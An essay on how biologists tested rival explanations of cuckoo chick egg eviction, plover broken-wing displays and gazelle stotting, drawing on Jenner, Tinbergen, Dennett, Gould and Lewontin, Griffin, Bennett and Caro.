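# Why Cuckoo Chicks Evict Eggs, Birds Feign Injury and Gazelles Stot: How Rival Explanations Were Tested

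## Three puzzling behaviours and what it means to explain them

Behavioural ecology is the branch of biology that studies how natural selection has shaped what animals do. Some of its longest arguments concern behaviours that look wasteful or dangerous yet persist over generations. A cuckoo hatchling pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. An uninjured plover drags a wing along the ground in front of a fox. A gazelle with a predator nearby leaps straight up on stiff legs when it could be running. Each behaviour could serve several purposes, including an obvious one, and biologists have had to work out which fits the facts.

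### The cuckoo, the plover and the gazelle

The common cuckoo is a brood parasite. The female lays in the nests of smaller birds, such as hedge sparrows and reed warblers, which incubate the egg and feed the chick. Edward Jenner's *Observations on the Natural History of the Cuckoo* (1788) contains the first eyewitness report of what the chick does to its nestmates. In June 1787 Jenner found a hedge sparrow's nest so close to the end of a hedge that he could see into it. A cuckoo had hatched there within the past day. Naked and still blind, it worked its rump and wings under a young hedge sparrow until the sparrow lay on the cuckoo's back. The cuckoo then raised its elbows to hold the sparrow in place and climbed backwards up the side of the nest. At the top it rested for a moment, threw the sparrow off with a jerk, felt about with its wingtips and dropped back into the nest.

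Jenner then put an egg in the nest, and the chick carried that up and threw it out too. Chicks sometimes drop the load on the way, rest a little and begin again. Their backs suit the job because they are broad and have a hollow in the middle, which fills in by about the twelfth day. *Our Common Cuckoo*, an early book on the species, includes a photograph of a chick at the rim with its wings held out, which stops the load from rolling back.

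It is odd that a blind, newly hatched cuckoo evicts the host's eggs, because its mother or an older cuckoo chick looks better equipped to do it. Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009) point out in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* that the mother has already visited the nest and taken at least one egg, and that an older cuckoo chick is larger than the host's young. Yet in great reed warbler nests the chick starts evicting on about its second day, and the urge has usually gone by the fifth. The effort also reduces its growth somewhat, as Grim, Rutila and colleagues found in *The cost of virulence* (2009).

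A ringed plover nests on open ground. When a fox or a person comes near, the parent may leave the nest and flutter slowly away with a wing spread and dragging, sometimes calling or flashing bright feathers. Once the intruder has followed it far enough from the nest, the bird takes off and flies normally. This is the broken-wing display, one of the distraction displays, in which a parent behaves conspicuously and may draw a predator away from eggs or young. *The broken-wing display across birds and the conditions for its evolution* (de Framond, Brumm and colleagues, 2022) reports it in 285 species from 52 families. The purple sandpiper has a different distraction display, in which it fluffs its feathers, squeals and dodges about like a small rodent.

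A plover that feigns injury makes itself easy to see, and apparently easy to catch, in front of an animal that might eat it, when it could sit tight and rely on camouflage or leave and nest again. According to Stanford University's *Distraction Displays*, parents take the biggest risks when they have put the most into the brood, which is just before the young leave the nest in species whose chicks hatch helpless, and at hatching in those whose chicks hatch well developed.

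Stotting, also called pronking, is leaping with all four feet off the ground at once and the legs held stiff. Gazelles do it before and while they run from a predator. The biologist Tim Caro saw Thomson's gazelles stot on more than 200 occasions, usually at a cheetah or at Caro himself. Science Frontiers' *How The Cheetah Lost Its Stotts* (1986) reported at least eleven published explanations. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne describes two disadvantages of stotting in Why Evolution Is True's *Antelope pronking* (2013): it uses energy that could go into running, and it makes the gazelle more visible.

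### Selection, fitness and function

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that leave more offspring become more common. An individual's fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave compared with others in its population. Biologists often widen this definition to include the individual's effects on its relatives, who carry many of the same genes.

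A behaviour can therefore spread despite its drawbacks if it adds more offspring than it loses. Suppose that a broken-wing display adds *b* to the survival chance of each of *n* young and *d* to the parent's own chance of dying, and that a surviving parent later raises an average of *R* more young. If we ignore what happens to orphaned chicks, natural selection favours the display when *nb* is greater than *dR*. With four young, a *b* of 0.1 and an *R* of 2, this holds as long as the added risk of death is below 0.2. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why danger alone doesn't make a behaviour a mistake.

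A behaviour's function is the effect that caused selection to spread or keep the behaviour. Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The functions of antlers*, distinguishes a function from a mere use. Males of many primate species display their penises when they threaten rivals, but it doesn't follow that this is why they have penises. Some traits have no function and exist only as by-products of something else. An animal need not have a behaviour's function in mind, a point behind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "free-floating rationale".

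### Four questions about one behaviour

"Why does the chick do that?" is several questions. In 1963 the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated four, taking three from the biologist Julian Huxley and adding development (Verhulst and Bolhuis 2010). Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sorts them into two pairs. One pair is mechanism, or how a trait works, and development, or how it forms within an individual's life. The other is function, or how the trait has affected fitness, and evolutionary history, or how it arose in the lineage. Eviction, in which a cuckoo chick pushes eggs or other chicks out of the nest, has an answer of each kind.

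The first thing to explain is how the cuckoo chick evicts eggs. It can't see, so touch presumably guides it, and Jenner thought its sensitive wingtips made up for the lack of sight. The trigger isn't specific to host eggs. *Quintuple parasitism of a great reed warbler nest by common cuckoos* (2021) describes a Hungarian nest with three warbler eggs and five cuckoo eggs, where the first cuckoo to hatch evicted everything except one cuckoo egg buried in the lining. Chicks also evict artificial eggs, which could never hatch into competitors. Honza, Vošlajerová and Moskát (2007), in *Eviction behaviour of the common cuckoo Cuculus canorus chicks*, filmed evictions by day and night, with the foster parents both present and absent. The chick's weight was related to when it first evicted, but temperature made no detectable difference.

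The question about development is how a day-old bird becomes strong enough to evict eggs. McClelland, Reynolds and colleagues (2021), in *Embryo movement is more frequent in avian brood parasites*, shone infrared light through 437 eggs of 14 species and counted the embryos' movements. Near hatching, common cuckoo embryos moved about 130 times a minute and great reed warbler embryos about 98. The movement may work as exercise. But embryos of parasites that kill their nestmates did not move significantly more than those of parasites that grow up beside them, so the movement may have more to do with breaking out of a thick shell. McClelland, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Highly virulent avian brood-parasitic species show elevated embryonic metabolic rates*, did find a difference, however. Around the middle of incubation, embryos of chick-killing species had higher metabolic rates than those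 of either milder parasites or hosts.

The usual explanation of eviction's function is that a chick alone in the nest doesn't have to share its food. On its evolutionary history, Krüger, Sorenson and Davies (2009), in *Does coevolution promote species richness in parasitic cuckoos?*, trace brood parasitism to three separate origins within the cuckoo family. Chicks in one branch, which includes the common cuckoo, evict their nestmates. Some New World cuckoos stab their nestmates with hooked bills, and crested cuckoos commonly grow up alongside theirs. Some members of the evicting branch later stopped evicting, most likely because their hosts' eggs and young were too big to move.

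None of these answers competes with the others. "It heaves because something touched it" and "it heaves because chicks that heaved in the past got more food" can both be true, and a complete account needs both. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) repeats Tinbergen's point that many apparent disagreements disappear once people see that they are answering different questions. Taborsky (2014) thinks that the scheme owes part of its fifty-year influence to a misunderstanding of Tinbergen's article, but the distinction between a trigger and a benefit seems to hold even if he is right. A claim about mechanism can sometimes conflict with a claim about function. The plover's display could have a function even if the bird is in a panic, but someone who claims that the plover is merely in a panic, and that the effect on the fox never mattered to selection, is denying that function.

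### Three acts under one name

The phrase "egg ejection" can cause confusion in cuckoo research because authors use it for the behaviour of three different birds. The cuckoo chick evicts eggs. The adult female cuckoo practises egg removal, taking a host egg when she lays her own. The host practises egg rejection, which means throwing out a foreign egg or abandoning the nest that holds it. *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* (2022) uses the phrase for the host, while the report on the Hungarian nest uses the verb "eject" for the chick.

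The three acts happen at different times and serve different interests. Removal happens when the cuckoo lays, and *Why cuckoos remove host eggs* (2023) describes females that bite the eggs in the nest and then carry off one, two, three or none. Hosts typically reject the cuckoo's egg while they are laying or incubating. *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution* (2016) sorts host responses into ejected, deserted and accepted, and a host that deserts can reject an egg without touching it. Eviction happens only after the cuckoo hatches, so a benefit to the chick can't explain what its mother did a fortnight earlier unless someone shows how the two are connected.

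Finding an egg out of place doesn't show which bird put it there. Jenner noticed that eggs went missing from hedge sparrow nests around the time the cuckoo laid, and he blamed the hedge sparrow, but the visiting cuckoo now seems more likely to have taken them. In the redstart study, 12 of 27 cuckoo eggs laid on camera ended up on the nest rim because the female had missed the cup; no bird had thrown them out. Some acts also fit none of the three terms. *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings* (2024) reports an adult cuckoo that removed all the young from a redstart nest in under a minute, and Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, discusses Australian hosts that pick up living parasite chicks and remove them.

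### When two explanations are rivals

Naturalists before Jenner knew that young hedge sparrows died when a cuckoo hatched among them. Some blamed the adult cuckoo. Others thought that the cuckoo chick smothered its nestmates with its bulk. Both ideas can be tested. If adult cuckoos did the killing, young hedge sparrows should survive in nests that hatch after the adults have left England in early July, but Jenner found that they were still turned out of these nests. If the chick smothered them, it would have to be much larger than its nestmates from the start, but the eggs differ too little in size for that.

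Either the foster parents or the chick could still have been responsible. In June 1786 Jenner took a cuckoo chick out of a nest and put in a hedge sparrow's egg that he had found caught on the outside. The egg hatched, and the hedge sparrows looked after the young bird for three hours. Then he put the cuckoo back. Within minutes of the parents' return the young sparrow was out of the nest, and when he put the sparrow back the same thing happened. Jenner concluded that the parents were throwing it out, since the cuckoo looked far too feeble to do so.

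The experiment could not show whether the cuckoo chick or the parents removed the young sparrows. If the cuckoo pushed them out, they would disappear only when a cuckoo was present, but the same would happen if the sight of a cuckoo somehow drove the parents to do it. Jenner got his answer the following summer by watching a cuckoo chick carry out an eviction. He also confined a cuckoo chick so that it could not push anything out, though it kept trying. If the parents were responsible, the young sparrows should still have vanished, but the parents fed all the chicks alike for four days, until something plundered the nest.

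For the purposes of testing, two explanations are rivals when some possible observation is more likely if one is true than if the other is. How strongly an observation *O* favours hypothesis *H₁* over *H₂* depends on the ratio P(*O* | *H₁*) / P(*O* | *H₂*). For Jenner's swap of 1786 the ratio was close to one, so the result should hardly have changed his view. A discriminating prediction concerns an observation for which the ratio is far from one.

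Jenner could settle his question by observation, but nobody can directly observe a behaviour's function, because the selection in question happened in past generations. Explanations of function therefore have to rely more on testing predictions. Coyne rejects the idea that stotting attracts mates, as the displays of male sage grouse do, because both sexes of gazelle stot and they do it outside any sexual context. Caro (2004), in *Adaptive significance of antipredator behaviour in artiodactyls*, used this approach on a much larger scale, deriving predictions from hypotheses about 17 antipredator behaviours and checking them against 200 species of even-toed hoofed mammals.

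Two of the leading explanations of stotting are hard to tell apart: perception advertisement, which signals to a predator that it has been seen, and quality advertisement, which signals that this gazelle would be hard to catch. Both predict that predators will give up more often on gazelles that stot, so counting abandoned hunts does little to distinguish them. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* (2023) suggests that perception advertisement should work before an attack, on predators that rely on surprise, and quality advertisement during the chase, on predators that run their prey down. Recording which kind of predator gazelles stot at most often therefore helps to distinguish the two explanations. But the paper also allows that one behaviour could serve both functions at different stages of a hunt, in which case good evidence for one explanation would not be evidence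 against the other.

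## Three views of where the purpose lies

A plover flutters away from its nest, dragging one wing. A fox follows it, and the eggs survive. Most people would say the bird did this to mislead the fox, but it isn't obvious what makes that true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the purpose lies in the history of selection and that the bird doesn't need to know anything about it. The zoologist Donald Griffin thought the bird itself might want the fox to follow. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought biologists were far too quick to see purposes of any kind.

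### Reasons that no animal has

In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), Dennett offered scientists who study animal minds a way to describe behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. An observer treats an animal as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them, predicts what it will do, and checks whether it does. He thought these scientists needed a method that allowed talk of beliefs and desires, which the behaviourists had banned, without committing them too early to one theory of how brains process information.

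Dennett's argument about the distraction display, which Benzon (2015) quotes at length in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, starts from the word "deception". If the bird really is a deceiver, it must understand a good deal about its situation. Dennett shows how much by writing the bird a speech, a device he took from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In the speech, the bird reasons that it can't protect its chicks and that the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it. The predator would chase the bird instead if it thought it had a fair chance of a catch, and signs that the bird couldn't fly would make it think so. The bird should therefore feign a broken wing.

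The speech requires the bird to have beliefs about the predator's beliefs, and Dennett thinks it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. In a more realistic speech, the bird would see a predator and suddenly feel an urge to do a silly dance. But that doesn't explain why the bird has this urge, or why it comes when a predator is near the nest. Dennett's answer is that birds have the urge because their ancestors' displays fooled predators. The long speech therefore gives the right reason for the display, and is wrong only in attributing it to the individual bird rather than the evolving genotype. Dennett jokingly credits "Mother Nature" with recognising the reason, but he doesn't think anyone recognised it.

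He calls this a free-floating rationale, meaning a reason why a behaviour is advantageous that shaped the behaviour through selection, even if no animal ever represented that reason. To represent a goal is, roughly, to have a brain state that stands for the goal and helps steer behaviour towards it.

Dennett says that a rationale is really there only if it helps to predict something. Many moths and butterflies have spots on their wings that look like eyes, though nobody thinks the insects devised them. If the spots work by startling or misleading predators that hunt by sight, moths that only bats have ever hunted shouldn't have them, and finding the spots on such moths would count against the explanation. So assuming that a trait is well designed for some job can lead to a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

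Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds*, treats the gazelle and the cuckoo the same way. A newly hatched cuckoo has useful knowledge built into its nervous system but can't apply it to anything except pushing eggs. He argues that so many animals should be like this because an animal can manage well with a list of rules such as "if you see *x*, do *A*; if you see *y*, do *B*". Selection can lengthen and refine the list without giving the animal any grasp of why the rules work. He suspects that animals come under pressure to represent their reasons only when they have to communicate about them, by arguing, explaining themselves or keeping secrets, and plovers rarely do this.

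His 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* calls this "competence without comprehension" and applies it to people as well. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, people digest meals and move the right muscles to grasp a doorknob for reasons that are not their own. The book's rule for animals is to credit them with understanding only when their behavior can't be explained without it.

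Benzon accepts nearly all of this but thinks the term "free-floating rationale" treats an idea as a thing. He says the reason is a concept in the observer's mind that corresponds to a pattern in how birds, chicks and predators interact. Dennett had already replied to similar critics in 2014 that rationales are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists. Observation seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, since both men say that the bird needn't know what it is doing and that the behaviour works by deceiving predators.

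A more serious problem is that Dennett calls it "too obvious" that the display exists because it deceives. He is similarly confident that gazelles stot to advertise their speed, although that was only one of many published explanations.

### The case against adaptive stories

Gould and Lewontin (1979) had attacked this confidence four years before Dennett's paper, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They begin with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Its central dome rests on rounded arches, and wherever two of these arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets spandrels, and the artists made good use of them. But the pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect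 made the spaces to hold them.

The other half of the title refers to Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biologists reasoned like Pangloss, splitting an organism into separate traits and explaining each one as the best design for some job. The only limit on perfection these biologists allowed was that a good design for one job might be a worse design for another. Gould and Lewontin still called natural selection the most important mechanism of evolution. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould says that their target was the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms.

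Of Gould and Lewontin's arguments, their complaint about method matters most for cuckoos and plovers. When one adaptive explanation fails, biologists look for another of the same kind. They once regarded horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as symbols in contests between males. Gould and Lewontin allow that the newer explanation may be right, but they object that the failure of the old one never seems to make anyone ask whether the trait is *for* anything. People often call an untested adaptive explanation a "just-so story", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump.

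Their main example is an experiment on mountain bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. While the male of a pair was out foraging, Barash mounted a stuffed male near the nest, then counted the returning male's aggressive approaches to the model and to his own mate. He did this three times at each of two nests, at ten-day intervals, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. Males were most aggressive in the first trial. Their aggression towards the model then fell steadily, and by the third trial their aggression towards the female had almost stopped. Barash concluded that males guard against being cuckolded while it can still happen and relax once the eggs are laid.

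But the males could have got used to the stuffed bird. Each male met the same one three times, so the stage of breeding and the number of previous meetings changed together, and both explanations predict a decline in aggression. Gould and Lewontin propose an easy test, which is to show some males the stuffed bird for the first time after the eggs are laid. These males should be calm if they are guarding against cuckoldry, but as aggressive as Barash's birds were in the first trial if familiarity explains the decline.

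Another team ran a modified version of the experiment on eastern bluebirds and found that males never turned on their mates after inspecting the model. The team suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so a male who drove his mate away would risk not finding another. It wrote that both sets of results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if careful study can never count against it. This seems fair as a criticism of how the team used the theory, though the suggestion about scarce females could be tested by removing females and seeing how quickly the males find new ones.

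### By-products, constraint, drift and history

Gould and Lewontin also list alternatives that they think biologists neglect, including genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is caused by luck in who survives and breeds. A new mutation that gives its bearers a small fitness advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population, so a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100. In a population of size *N*, slightly harmful variants often take over by chance if *Ns* is about 1 or less. Biologists therefore can't assume that a mutation arose and spread just because it would have been useful.

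A trait may also be a by-product of selection on something else. Selecting mice only for body size also changes their brain size, in a regular proportion, so that proportion may not need an adaptive explanation of its own. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have come with the growth of its head and hind legs, whatever the animal then did with them. Development can also limit which changes are possible, because the effects of early errors in building an embryo accumulate. Where several solutions are equally good, history can determine which one evolves. *Cerion* land snails on windy Bahamian coasts have evolved white, thick, squat shells, but they have two ways of becoming white, two of becoming thick and three of becoming squat. All 12 combinations occur, and Gould and Lewontin doubt that any advantage explains why one island has one combination and the next island has another.

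These alternatives are not equally plausible for these behaviours. Drift is a poor explanation of a risky display found in so many families of birds, because the display would have had to spread by chance repeatedly and then persist. By-product explanations are much stronger, since a frightened parent might stumble about for reasons unrelated to misleading a fox. History also matters, particularly in explaining why one cuckoo species evicts its nestmates and another stabs them.

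Gould and Lewontin say they would object much less if an adaptive explanation could be dismissed after failing an explicit test. To satisfy them, a researcher would have to name a result that would refute the explanation, then consider non-adaptive explanations if that result occurred. The successful prediction would also have to be one that didn't follow equally well from by-products or familiarity, as with the missing bluebird trial. Evidence that a trait is useful today wouldn't be enough to explain why it first arose.

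By-product explanations can also be tested. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a V-shaped pattern that recurs in mollusc shells. In many clams it is hidden, because the animals live buried or have a thick covering over the shell. In one species that lives on branching hydrozoan colonies, the pattern works as camouflage and varies much less from shell to shell. We would expect this difference if growth produces the pattern whether or not it is useful, and selection acts on it only where it is.

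Gould and Lewontin also retell a story in which the philosopher Herbert Spencer told the scientist Francis Galton that the ridges on fingertips must protect the delicate mouths of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges. Gould and Lewontin tell this as a joke about adaptationist thinking, but it also helps Dennett's case, because Spencer's explanation implied that the glands open between the ridges, and Galton had looked and found that they don't.

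### What the defenders concede

In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, subtitled "The 'Panglossian paradigm' defended", Dennett accepts that Gould and Lewontin had identified real pitfalls of careless adaptationist thinking, but denies that they had found a fundamental objection to adaptationism. Biologists disagreed widely in the commentaries printed with the paper. Dawkins (1983) titled his *Adaptationism was always predictive and needed no defense*, and Lewontin (1983) titled his *Elementary errors about evolution*.

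The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr replied to the spandrels paper in the same year in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* He conceded that adaptationists had often been careless, that treating an organism as a bundle of separate traits was a mistake, and that selection doesn't produce perfection. But he saw nothing wrong with trying a second hypothesis when the first fails, because all scientists do it. He added that asking what an organ is for had served physiologists well for centuries. Mayr thought that biologists should try explanations by selection first and turn to chance only for what was left over, since nobody can prove directly that chance produced a trait. This argument is reasonable for chance but works less well for by-products, because biologists can derive predictions from a by-product explanation and test it from the start, as with Seilacher's shells.

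Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith answered a different part of the criticism in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990). An optimality model lists an animal's options, specifies what each would add to its fitness, and works out which is best. They concede that such models can't show that animals are optimal, because the models assume it. Researchers use them to test whether the rest of the model is right, including the options, their drawbacks and the measure of success.

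Parker's earlier work on yellow dung flies is an example. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his next mating. If *G*(*t*) is the share of eggs he fertilises in *t* minutes, and he needs about 156 minutes to find a female and later guard her, he does best by maximising *G*(*t*) / (156 + *t*). He should therefore stop when another minute with this female would gain him less than his average per minute over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. From the measured curve of *G*, Parker predicted about 41 minutes, and real males took about 36. The prediction was close, though it could easily have been far out. The gap suggests that the model left something out, but any proposal about what that is needs its own test, or the critics' complaint applies again.

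The same reasoning can extend the earlier model of the broken-wing display. Suppose there are *n* young in the nest and a surviving parent would raise *R* more later. Let *x* be how boldly the parent displays, *b*(*x*) the added survival of each chick and *d*(*x*) the added risk to the parent. The parent gains most where *nb*(*x*) − *Rd*(*x*) is largest. If each increase in boldness adds less benefit and more risk than the last, the best level of boldness is where *nb*′(*x*) = *Rd*′(*x*), and it rises with *n* and falls with *R*. Parents should therefore take more risk when they have more young and less when they have better prospects of breeding again.

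Birds might not do this, so the prediction is testable. But confirming it wouldn't show that the display deceives predators. The model predicts the same rule for a parent that attacks the fox, because it leaves out how the behaviour saves the chicks.

Hudson Kern Reeve and Paul Sherman, in *Adaptation and the Goals of Evolutionary Research* (1993), proposed separating the question of why a trait persists from the question of how it arose. They define an adaptation as the variant with the highest fitness among a specified set of variants in a given environment. Biologists can therefore measure adaptation in living animals, though Reeve and Sherman concede to Gould and Lewontin that the result may be no evidence of how the trait arose. The result also depends on which variants the researcher includes. A broken-wing display might give a bird higher fitness than doing nothing but lower fitness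 than staying on the nest. The display could have begun as panic, but if it now persists because it leads foxes away, that is its function on this approach.

Dennett concedes in *The intentional stance* (1987) that evolution doesn't give us the best of all possible worlds, and in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) he agrees with Lewontin that no principle guarantees optimal results. He also discusses snails whose parasites castrate them. The philosopher Ringen had said that optimality principles predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett replies that they may, but that the snails may instead die out, and the parasites with them, or the two may persist in some rough cycle. That seems right, but a prediction that allows all of these outcomes can't fail, so the general assumption of good design doesn't predict much. The useful predictions come from particular claims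 about what a trait does, such as the claim that eyespots work on predators that hunt by sight.

### An animal that wants the outcome

By the time Griffin turned to animal minds, he was already famous for helping to discover that bats find their way by echoes. He called the new field cognitive ethology, and he opens his book *Animal Thinking* (1984) by asking what it is like to be an animal and what monkeys, crows and bees think about. He wanted to know whether animals are conscious and, if so, what they are conscious of. Most of the thoughts he had in mind were simple, such as wanting some food and believing it is in a certain place.

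His best evidence was the versatility of animals, which often deal sensibly with situations that neither evolution nor training could have prepared them for in detail. He also hoped that scientists could learn what animals think from the signals they exchange. And he argued that because a small brain has little room for separate instructions covering every emergency, an animal might do better with a simple idea of what it wants and some ways of getting it. But Dennett points out in *Kinds of Minds* that nobody knows how many separate rules a nervous system can hold, and suggests that a few hundred thousand might run together without trouble.

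Griffin's view is compatible with explanations by selection. If wanting the fox to follow makes plovers better at leading foxes away, selection could favour plovers that want it. In Tinbergen's terms, that desire would be part of the mechanism, and saving the chicks would still be the function. Griffin and Dennett disagree about how much evidence it takes to credit an animal with a goal.

Griffin made the question harder than necessary by tying it to consciousness. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without being conscious of them or having general concepts that it can use in any context. The animal needs some separation between means and ends, so that when one way of getting something fails, it can try another.

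Hurley contrasts this with a conditioned response. An animal that always gets food in one place comes to salivate there. If an experimenter then withholds the food whenever it salivates, it salivates anyway, and it keeps approaching the place even when approaching makes the food disappear. So it isn't salivating *in order to* get food. The response isn't completely rigid, however, because rats approach less if the food has come to make them ill. An animal can therefore be sensitive to the value of an outcome without being sensitive to whether its own behaviour causes that outcome. Carolyn Ristau looked for flexibility of this kind in piping plovers.

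### Bennett's objection

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with Dennett on most things but thought Dennett made it too easy to infer thought from behaviour. He first raised this objection in 1983, and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett 1993) gives what he considers a better version. Dennett has two rules for interpreting animals. The first is to assume that an animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants, and the second is not to credit it with more thought than the facts require. Bennett calls these "two extremely mild constraints".

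The first rule only restricts how an animal's beliefs and wants fit together, so different interpretations of the same behaviour can satisfy it. The plover might want the fox to follow and think a dragging wing will attract it, or it might want to frighten the fox and think a dragging wing looks frightening. The second rule can eliminate unnecessarily elaborate interpretations, but a simple interpretation can still be wrong.

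Bennett's remedy is the unity condition. A sea creature that waved its tentacles and brought them to its mouth whenever it detected a certain chemical would not meet it, because one stimulus produces one movement and saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. But suppose an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The situations share only the availability of food, and the movements only a tendency to get it. Saying "it wants food" unites these otherwise unrelated facts and supports new predictions, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit in some way or other. Because an animal can snap at a piece of bark that looks like a fly, Bennett adds that the situations need only resemble ones in which food is available.

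The condition also helps observers work out *what* an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to climb trees, or it might want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. To support the second interpretation, an observer would need cases in which the companions respond to the call with something other than climbing that also makes sense when a leopard is nearby.

Dennett replied that his constraints are "not mild at all" and that everything useful in Bennett's example follows from them. He also doubted that the unity condition could separate real wants from apparent ones, since one theorist may see a single want where another sees a long list of reflexes. He is right that somebody can always write such a list after the event, but a list compiled from past cases gives no guidance about a new one, whereas "it wants the fox to leave" does. Bennett's version is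 also more useful for planning experiments, because it calls for situations that look different to the bird and have in common only that a predator threatens the nest.

The two men also disagreed about the role of evolutionary history. Dennett held that we can't say what an animal believes or wants without relying on what natural selection designed it to do. Bennett answered that people understood animals' wants for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. If Bennett is right, an experimenter can find out whether a plover has a goal without first settling why its display evolved.

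### Where the views part

Whether a behaviour benefits the animal performing it is the least divisive question. Dennett, Griffin and their critics could all accept a field study showing that plovers that display raise more young than those that don't. They would draw different conclusions from it, because Gould and Lewontin would not accept that a present benefit explains the display's origin.

The effect that produces the benefit is more open to disagreement. If gazelles that stot escape more often, Dennett's method gives one rationale for perception advertisement and another for quality advertisement. Showing that a behaviour is beneficial is therefore not enough to identify its free-floating rationale.

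Gould and Lewontin disagree with the adaptationists mainly over whether the behaviour could be a by-product. The best evidence against a by-product is a detail of timing, form or direction that the by-product explanation does not predict. For example, if panic alone produced the plover's fluttering, the bird should be about as likely to flutter towards the nest as away from it. Even a by-product may turn out to be useful, and selection may then maintain or improve it.

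Griffin and Dennett disagree about whether the animal must represent the goal, and the answer may differ between species. The cuckoo chick evicts even artificial eggs, so a short list of rules seems enough to account for its behavior. A plover faces a moving predator and can respond in several ways, so an experimenter can vary much more.

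## Whom is a stotting gazelle signalling to?

A stotting gazelle is visible to both the predator and the rest of the herd. Its leaps might be beneficial because they affect the predator, because they affect other gazelles, or for some reason that doesn't depend on being seen. In 1986 Tim Caro published a review of the existing explanations, along with field tests of them on Thomson's gazelles in the Serengeti, Tanzania.

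### Leaps that need no audience

Two observations count against the idea that stotting is simply a good way to travel, either because bounding is faster or because it clears bushes that would slow a runner. First, the movement doesn't look like an efficient way to cover ground. The zoologist Fritz Walther, quoted in *Sacrifice or Betrayal?* (2012), described how the gazelle springs from low in the leg with its front legs together and its hind legs together, lands on all four at about the same time, and often bounces again. The more serious problem is that Thomson's gazelles don't stot when a predator is within about 40 metres, which is when they most need speed.

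The answer may differ for animals that live among bushes. Caro's later comparison of hoofed mammals supported two explanations for stotting, that it is a signal and that it helps animals clear obstacles.

Play may explain why young gazelles often stot when nothing threatens them, but it doesn't explain why adults stot mainly at predators. The idea that the young are practising also leaves the function of stotting unexplained.

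In 1979 Tony Pitcher suggested that stotting gives a gazelle a better view, an idea known as the anti-ambush hypothesis. When one cheetah or lion is visible, others may be lying in wait, and a gazelle that runs from the first could run into another. By leaping, it can look for the others and choose a safer route. Caro's observations of Thomson's gazelles didn't support this hypothesis. It should apply best where something blocks the gazelle's view from the ground, and much of the Serengeti is short grass.

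The first evidence for Pitcher's idea came from a different animal in different terrain. In *Effects of risk assessment, predator behavior, and habitat on escape behavior*, Stankowich and Coss (2007) had a person walk towards groups of black-tailed deer in a more or less threatening way. The deer trotted and stotted for longer when the approach was more threatening, and tended to run uphill and into taller vegetation. A jump should improve the view in tall vegetation, so the direction of flight fits Pitcher's idea. The longer stotting is weaker evidence, because a deer signalling to the person might also stot for longer when the threat was greater.

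Stotting might also be a by-product of fright, with no function. If so, we would expect more of it as the predator gets closer, but gazelles stop stotting once the predator is within 40 metres. The idea that stotting is a by-product of milder excitement is harder to rule out, and it would explain why young animals make the same leaps in play. But it wouldn't obviously explain why adults stot much more at some predators than at others.

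### Signals to other gazelles

The alarm explanation began with Richard Estes and John Goddard's observations of wild dogs hunting in the 1960s. They saw stotting spread through the gazelles in a wave ahead of the dogs, after which nearly every gazelle in sight fled. They thought stotting was undoubtedly a warning, but found it hard to see what the stotting individual gained, since one that just ran seemed more likely to survive. In 1970 the writer Robert Ardrey answered that the individual takes the risk and the population benefits.

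Most biologists now reject that kind of answer. In a herd where only some gazelles give warnings, the others benefit without taking the risk and leave more offspring, so the warning should disappear. It can persist if it helps relatives. Suppose that stotting lowers a gazelle's own chance of survival by *c* and raises that of each of *n* companions by *b*, and that *r* measures how closely they are related to it. Selection favours the warning when *rnb* is greater than *c*. Among unrelated gazelles *r* is zero, so selection would not favour a warning that lowered the stotting gazelle's chance of survival at all.

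But Caro found that stotting takes up almost no extra time when a gazelle is fleeing slowly. If *c* is tiny, even a few distant relatives in the herd could make a warning worthwhile, so the argument based on *c* is weaker than it looked in the 1970s. The wave that Estes and Goddard saw isn't strong evidence for the alarm explanation either, because gazelles would benefit from reacting to a neighbour that had obviously seen a predator, whatever the neighbour's leaps were for.

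A related explanation is that stotting keeps the herd together. The conspicuous leaps might help gazelles bunch up and flee in coordination, which makes them harder for a predator to pick off.

A fawn that stots may be signalling to its mother that something has disturbed it and it needs help. Caro's data supported this explanation, one of only two that received positive support in the field tests. But it applies only to fawns, so adults that stot at cheetahs must do so for another reason. That reason is unlikely to be attracting mates, as Coyne argued, because both sexes stot.

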